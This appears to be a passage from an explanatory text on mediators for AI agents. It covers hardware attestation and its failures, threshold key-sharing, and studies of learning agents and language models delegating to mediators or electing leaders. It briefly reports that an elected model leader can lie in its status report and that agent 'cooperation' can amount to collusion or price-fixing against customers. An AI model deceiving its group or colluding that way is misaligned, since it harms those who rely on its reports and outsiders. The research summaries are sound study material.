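The same guide warns that attestation proves which code is loaded, not that the code is correct. If the hauliers' dispatch program mistakenly always favours the first firm, attestation will still confirm that exactly this program is running. It also can't show that the information the program receives is true, or that a member has put all its lorries under the program's control. The machine's owner can still switch it off. Members therefore need other evidence that everyone will obey the coordinator.

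### Bargaining inside the hardware

Secure hardware can also help parties who have to reveal something before they can agree. In the discussion of mergers, one participant imagined an agent that demands a larger share because it has a secret advantage in a possible war. If the agent proves this by revealing the secret, it may lose the advantage. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) described a similar paradox for inventors. A buyer will not pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but may no longer need to pay after learning it.

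*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and seller of an invention each send an AI agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. The seller's agent can explain the invention freely because nothing leaves the hardware during the talks. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention's details and the buyer's commitment to pay together, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes. If they do not agree, the buyer learns nothing.

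The arrangement works by changing the disagreement point. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to the buyer, while the inventor cannot earn anything from it alone. If the inventor explains it in an ordinary meeting, the buyer can use it without paying. The buyer's disagreement payoff is then 100 and the inventor's is 0, so there is no surplus to divide. The inventor expects this and keeps quiet, so both get nothing. Inside the hardware, both disagreement payoffs are 0 even after the buyer's agent has seen the invention, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 50.

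The agents in this proposal decide only what to disclose and how much to pay, and their owners can limit both. Real AI agents make mistakes, so the buyer can set a maximum budget and the seller a minimum price. In the model by Stephenson and colleagues, these limits preserve most of the gains. The hardware can fully protect inventions only up to a certain value. A seller whose invention is worth more still does better by revealing part of it than by revealing nothing.

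### When the hardware fails

A limit on value makes sense because a more valuable secret justifies a more expensive attack. Recent attacks show that the limit matters in practice. In 2025, researchers disclosed two ways to extract secrets from trusted execution environments with a device attached to the machine's memory. The attacker needs physical access, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats machines in well-guarded data centres as safer than others. A full fix requires changing the processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) then showed that software alone could extract a root secret from one generation of AMD's server chips.

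If attackers obtain the key that signs attestation reports, they can produce a valid report for a program that is not running. Members then face the problem that Freeman's procedure was meant to solve, and the report gives them false reassurance. A coalition has particular reason to be careful about who keeps the machine, because a member who runs it in its own office has both physical access and something to gain from an attack. An outside company with a guarded data centre is safer, as long as no member can bribe it.

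### Sharing the keys

Members can also avoid depending on a single machine or person through shared authority, in which no member can direct the coordinator alone. For example, the coordinator could accept an instruction only if it carries a valid digital signature, which can only be produced with a secret key. With threshold signing, each member holds a share of that key, and a fixed number of members must take part to sign an instruction.

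A straight line on a graph illustrates how people can share a secret in this way. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each member holds a different point on the line. Any two members can use their points to draw the line and read off the secret. One member alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require four members instead of two, the group uses a curve that takes four points to determine. In threshold signing, each member uses their share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one without anyone revealing their share.

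If five members share a key and four must sign, three colluders cannot issue an instruction by themselves, but two members can block every instruction by refusing to sign. The table shows how these limits change with the number of signatures required. The last two columns assume that each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of refusing to sign.

| Signatures required | Colluders needed to take control | Refusals needed to block | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
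|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

With *n* members and *k* required signatures, *k* colluding members can take control, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block action by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so a group of a given size can make capture harder only by making deadlock easier. A larger group can make both harder. With seven members and four required signatures, for example, either takes four members. The table understates the chance of capture, because its figures are based on independent decisions and members who can profit from collusion will not decide independently.

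The number of signatures required also affects how members divide their gains. If four of five members can authorise any payment, they can leave out the fifth and split £100 into shares of £25 instead of £20. The coalition can prevent this by writing the division into the coordinator's program and requiring all five signatures to change it. Four signatures could still be enough for everyday decisions, such as which routes to drive.

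Requiring all five signatures lets each member veto changes, and the value of a veto depends on what happens during a deadlock. Suppose the members earn 20 each under the present policy, and a better policy would raise their total from 100 to 120. If the present policy continues until they all agree, an equal split of the surplus gives each of them 24. If the coordinator instead stops working until they agree, the disagreement point is what each can earn without it. Two members who could earn 10 each on their own would then get 30 each, while the other three, who could earn nothing, would get 20 each, the same as they earn now, even though the better policy needs their signatures.

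## Learning agents and language models offered a mediator

Mediator theory assumes that members understand the published rule and pick their best reply to it, but real members may do neither. Researchers have tested how much this matters using programs that learn by trial and error and language models that read a description of the game.

### A mediator that makes no client worse off

A strict mediator never has to punish anyone if all the players delegate to it at once, but learning programs rarely do. They begin by trying actions at random, so a program that delegates early usually does so while others are still choosing their own actions. The mediator then has the program punish the others, which may hurt the program too, so it learns not to delegate.

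In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) designed a mediator for such players. Every player submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it. Those who agree are the mediator's clients. The mediator calculates what each client would get from the submitted actions, then looks for the clients' actions that give them the highest total without giving any client less than that. If fewer than two players delegate, it changes nothing.

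In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit defection and delegate, the mediator replaces mutual defection, which gives each player 1, with mutual cooperation, which gives each 2. If one submits cooperation and the other defection, the cooperator still gets 0 and the defector 3, because mutual cooperation would lower the defector's payoff to 2. Both players therefore do best to submit defection and delegate.

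The submitted actions are the disagreement point, which gives players a reason to choose them aggressively. In Chicken, two clients who both submit "dare" have a disagreement point of (−10, −10), and the mediator prevents the crash. Every other outcome has the same total, so the rule does not determine which client yields.

McAleer and colleagues prove that with two players, delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly. With more players, staying out can be better. If all three players submit "keep" to the mediator in the public goods game where the pot doubles, each ends with 2. But the mediator would also contribute for any two clients, since both gain, so a player who stays out and keeps ends with 7/3.

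McAleer and colleagues compared their mediator with one that punishes any agent that refuses to delegate by pushing its payoff as low as possible. In one test, two agents played a simple video game in which they collected apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Each agent could delegate all its moves at the start. The agents learned to delegate every time to the new mediator but never learned to delegate to the punishing one, because an agent that tried it usually had a partner that had not delegated, and both then scored badly.

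In another test, a platform booked tables at 300 restaurants for diners modelled on Yelp reviewers. When the platform knew the diners' tastes exactly, the new mediator did almost as well as a planner who assigned everyone a table. When the diners also had strong tastes the platform could not see, the mediator did much better than the planner, because diners could refuse when the platform misjudged what they wanted.

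These tests used a very harsh punishment for comparison. A mediator that punished only as much as necessary might have kept more clients.

### Training the mediator too

Ivanov and colleagues let the mediator learn alongside the agents. Its reward is the total that its current clients earn, while each agent learns only from its own reward. These rewards were enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents joined the mediator about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate when both had joined and to defect on behalf of an agent that joined alone.

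In other games, clients can leave a mediator that only maximises their total payoff. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two conditions to the mediator's training. On average, a client must get at least as much as it would by leaving, and an outsider must get no more than it would by joining. If clients would do better outside, the training puts increasing weight on each client's own payoff. If outsiders would do worse by joining, it subtracts a growing share of the outsiders' payoffs from the mediator's score. The mediator then learns to contribute less often on behalf of an incomplete coalition.

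The conditions made a large difference in the public goods game. On a scale from 0 (lowest reward) to 1 (highest), three players reached 0.65 with a mediator that only maximised the total and 0.89 with one that also met the conditions. With 10 or 25 players, rewards were close to 0 with the first mediator and stayed above 0.8 with the second. In the three-player game, the trained mediator contributed for a remaining pair 77% of the time, close to the ideal 75%.

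A second game shows how such a mediator divides the gains. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 can also sacrifice its own payoff to give player 1 a large one:

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

The sacrifice produces the highest total, so a mediator that maximizes only the total chooses it. Player 2 would get 0 by joining and can get 1 by defecting, so it stays out. The best policy that keeps player 2 in is to choose the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half. Player 2 then expects 1, the same as without the mediator, and player 1 expects 3.5. The trained mediator chose the sacrifice slightly less often, 40% of the time, which gives player 1 about 3.2 and player 2 about 1.2.

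Both players have a fallback payoff of 1, so player 1 gets the entire surplus under the fair coin. The Nash bargaining solution would use the sacrifice only one time in 12, for payoffs of 2.25 and 1.83. A mediator trained to maximise the total payoff gives the member who makes the sacrifice just enough to stay.

Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a decision to join the mediator lasts. In a game of two rounds, mutual cooperation gives player 1 −1 and player 2 4 in the first round, then gives each player 2 in the second. Mutual defection gives both players 0 in either round. When the agents could decide before each round, player 1 almost never joined in the first round. When they had to decide once for both rounds, player 1 expected a total of 1 from joining and joined 99% of the time.

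In a ten-round public goods game with three players, binding the agents for the whole game raised the reward more than the two conditions did. The reward rose from 0.15 to 0.96 without the conditions and from 0.48 to 0.99 with them. A longer commitment lets a member's gains in some rounds make up for losses in others, but it also stops the member from leaving once losses begin.

### Language models that design their own mediator

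The programs in these experiments needed many rounds of practice. A language model can read the rules and decide at once, and it can also write a mediator's rule itself. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were the first to offer language models a mediator, in *CoopEval*. They told each model to maximise its own points and tested six: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B.

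The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game in which the pot grows by half, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2. In the trust game, player 1 decides whether to hand over more money to invest, and player 2 decides whether to share the returns. If player 1 invests, each gets 10 when player 2 shares, but player 2 gets 20 by keeping everything. If player 1 does not invest and player 2 does not share, each gets 4.

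Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before. In one version, they can also see the histories of their partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can delegate their move to a mediator.
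- **Contracts:** players can sign an agreement that attaches a payment or a reward to each action.

For mediation, each model proposes a mediator by listing the action the mediator will take for each possible number of clients. The models then vote for all the proposals they approve of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and ties are broken at random. After seeing the winning proposal, each model either delegates to the mediator or plays directly. Contracts are proposed and voted on in the same way, but the winning contract takes effect only if every model signs it.

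### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these methods can support cooperation among selfish players. With a mediator or a contract, the players can reach any outcome that they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the game, and can do so in an equilibrium in which nobody gains by changing their plan at any stage. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with the longer histories, if another round is likely enough.

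For mediation, the proof uses a mediator that plays the better outcome if everyone delegates and the original equilibrium if only some do. All players propose this mediator, approve only of it, and delegate if it wins. A player who refuses then faces opponents playing the original equilibrium, and so gets no more than the equilibrium payoff.

The theorem does not rule out worse equilibria, such as everyone defecting whatever the mediator offers. It also does not establish which outcome the players will choose if several are better than the equilibrium. Its guarantee is much the same for every method, so it gives no reason to expect one method to work better than another.

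### How well the models cooperated

The methods differed greatly in the experiment. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models played in every possible combination, including against copies of themselves.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After better-scoring models spread |
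|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own histories | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

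Without any of these methods, the newer models defected almost every time. Reputation helped least, and giving the models more information about past partners made the results worse. Mediators and contracts, the two methods that bind the players, worked best.

Nearly all of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. Larger groups are more likely to contain a model that doesn't join. If two of the six models always refused and the other four always joined, every member would join in 44% of pairs but only 30% of groups of three.

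Contracts need everyone's signature too, but the models signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator. Choosing an action after signing is also easier. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing the best action whatever the other players did.

### Why some models stayed out

Scores for mediation averaged 0.70 but varied widely between models. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, but Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24. Qwen and GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best action but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

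GPT-4o was also the only model that often cooperated without a mediator, doing so about half the time in three of the games. How often a model cooperates without a mediator is therefore a poor guide to how well it will use one.

Tewolde and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate what would happen if users kept switching to better models. All six models started out equally common, and those that scored better gradually became more common. With a mediator, the population ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.00 on average, because the models that did not use the mediator scored lower and became rare. Without one, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the process drove out the models that still cooperated. The models themselves learned nothing, so the score of 1.00 reflects which models remained and is a poor forecast for a coalition that cannot choose its members.

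Some of the proposed mediators were also badly designed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals by GPT-4o in both games, Qwen in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 in the public goods game.

A common mistake is for the mediator to keep cooperating on behalf of a client whose partner has refused to delegate. Suppose a mediator in the traveller's dilemma names a price of 5 for both players if both delegate, and also names 5 for a lone client. A player who refuses can then name 4 and earn 6, instead of the 5 from delegating. If the mediator names 2 for a lone client, a refuser can earn at most 2.

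The many bad proposals did less harm than might be expected, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70–90% of the time. Mediation in the public goods game was an exception, which may help explain mediation's low score there.

With the right mediator, delegating in the prisoner's dilemma is never worse than playing directly, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that no mediator of the kind they study can guarantee this in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, a seller's best price is 4 if the other seller names 5, but 2 if the other names 3. If only one seller delegates, the mediator must set that seller's price without knowing the other's. Players in these two games therefore need some confidence that the others will delegate.

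Contracts may be harder to understand in other settings. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a game in which players only have to coordinate on the better of two equilibria, which gives each player 5. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged 4.6 and 4.8 with a mediator, but only 3.5 each with contracts.

### Equal splits, perfect enforcement and outsiders

The four games involve very little bargaining over who gets what. In each game, all players get the same payoff as one another if everyone cooperates, and also if everyone defects. The mediators also had to play the same action for all their clients, so they could not send two jobs to different machines or ask one member to make a sacrifice for another.

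Contracts allow unequal divisions, and the results suggest that models can lose out under them. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. However, Claude's average varied widely between runs, and each combination was run only three times. The full experiment covers more than 50,000 decisions, so its overall averages are much more reliable than the results of any single match-up.

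The experimenters' software carried out the winning mediator's rule exactly, so the models did not have to verify a program, watch a machine or worry that the coordinator had been bribed. They also knew every payoff, which members of a real coalition rarely do. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The gap between GPT-4o and the others suggests that these newer models would make fewer mistakes about when to delegate, but more capable models may also be better at proposing rules that favour themselves.

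Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can be harmful if the agents disregard everyone else's interests, as in collusion. In one of their own games, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers "cooperate" by both charging 5 instead of 2, which would be price-fixing in a real market. The payoffs don't include the customers, so a higher price counts as a pure gain in the experiment.

### Leaders elected by language models

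Groups of language models can also elect one of their own members, as Nash's players did. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested this with groups that harvest a shared resource, such as fish. After each harvest, the remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum size. If the stock falls too low, the simulation ends.

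At the start of each cycle, four candidates publish their plans for managing the resource. The other members vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes the leader. Everyone then decides privately how much to harvest. At first only the leader sees the true figures, and the leader reports on them before the group discusses what to do next.

Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates attitudes ranging from altruistic (putting the group's reward above their own) to competitive (wanting to earn more than the others). Electing a leader raised the group's welfare by 55% and its survival time by 129%, and led to better results than having a fixed leader. The groups most often elected candidates who aimed to maximise the group's reward, much as the participants in Cologne tended to vote out selfish agents.

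These leaders have far less power than Nash's elected agents. They cannot harvest for anyone or divide the catch, and members can ignore the winning plan. A leader can also lie in the report, although the others may find out when the figures come out in later cycles. The gain therefore comes from a shared plan and the discussion around it. This may work because language models are fairly willing to follow a plan they have just voted on. Members who reason only about their own payoffs, as the models in *CoopEval* mostly did, would have less reason to follow it.

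Selfish leaders do not always do worse. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had language models play the board game Port of Mars, in which players collect points for themselves but must also put time and resources into keeping a shared colony alive. As Faulkner and colleagues summarise the results, less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive, possibly because they urged the others to maintain it while collecting points for themselves. This would leave their followers contributing more of the time and resources needed for the group to survive.

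### Mediators that only suggest

A coordinator with still less power can propose an agreement and let the members vote on it. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) study how a group can agree on a text, such as a constitution for an online community. Each member has an ideal text and begins as a coalition of one. The mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and suggests a compromise, and the members who approve it form a new coalition. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

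In the simulations, between 10 and 1,000 members each had an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. A program turned every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar numbers. The mediator prompted GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined the views of two coalitions, and suggested the one closest to the average of the two, with more weight on the larger coalition.

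| How the mediator finds a compromise | Average number of suggestions needed |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best of ten sentences (three different prompts) | 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 |
| Asks for a single sentence | 7.5 |
| Asks for a random sentence | 41.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking the model to combine the two views, and choosing among ten attempts helps a little more. The rules for leaving a coalition matter too. In some simulated groups, members could move to a new coalition only if enough of their current partners also approved, and the compromises were closer to what the members wanted. But when members also refused anything worse for them than the existing text, some groups failed to agree even after 10,000 suggestions.

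The status quo is the fallback, and a member in the basic model approves any text that is closer to their ideal. The further the status quo is from a member's ideal, the more texts that member will accept. In one of the paper's examples, three members' ideals are at distances of 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. The mediator suggests a text at a distance of 1 from the second and third members' ideals. Both approve, and the process stops because they are a majority. The distances between the members' ideals imply that this text is 4 away from the first member's ideal, which is still much closer than the status quo, but the mediator never has to offer that member anything.

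The votes in these simulations came from a formula, so they do not show whether people would accept the compromises. The simulations also do not test what happens when members misreport their preferences. The mediator knows every member's ideal text, but a real member could gain by reporting an extreme one to pull the average in their direction. Briman and colleagues leave such strategic behaviour to future work, along with ways to give minorities a proportionate influence on the final text.
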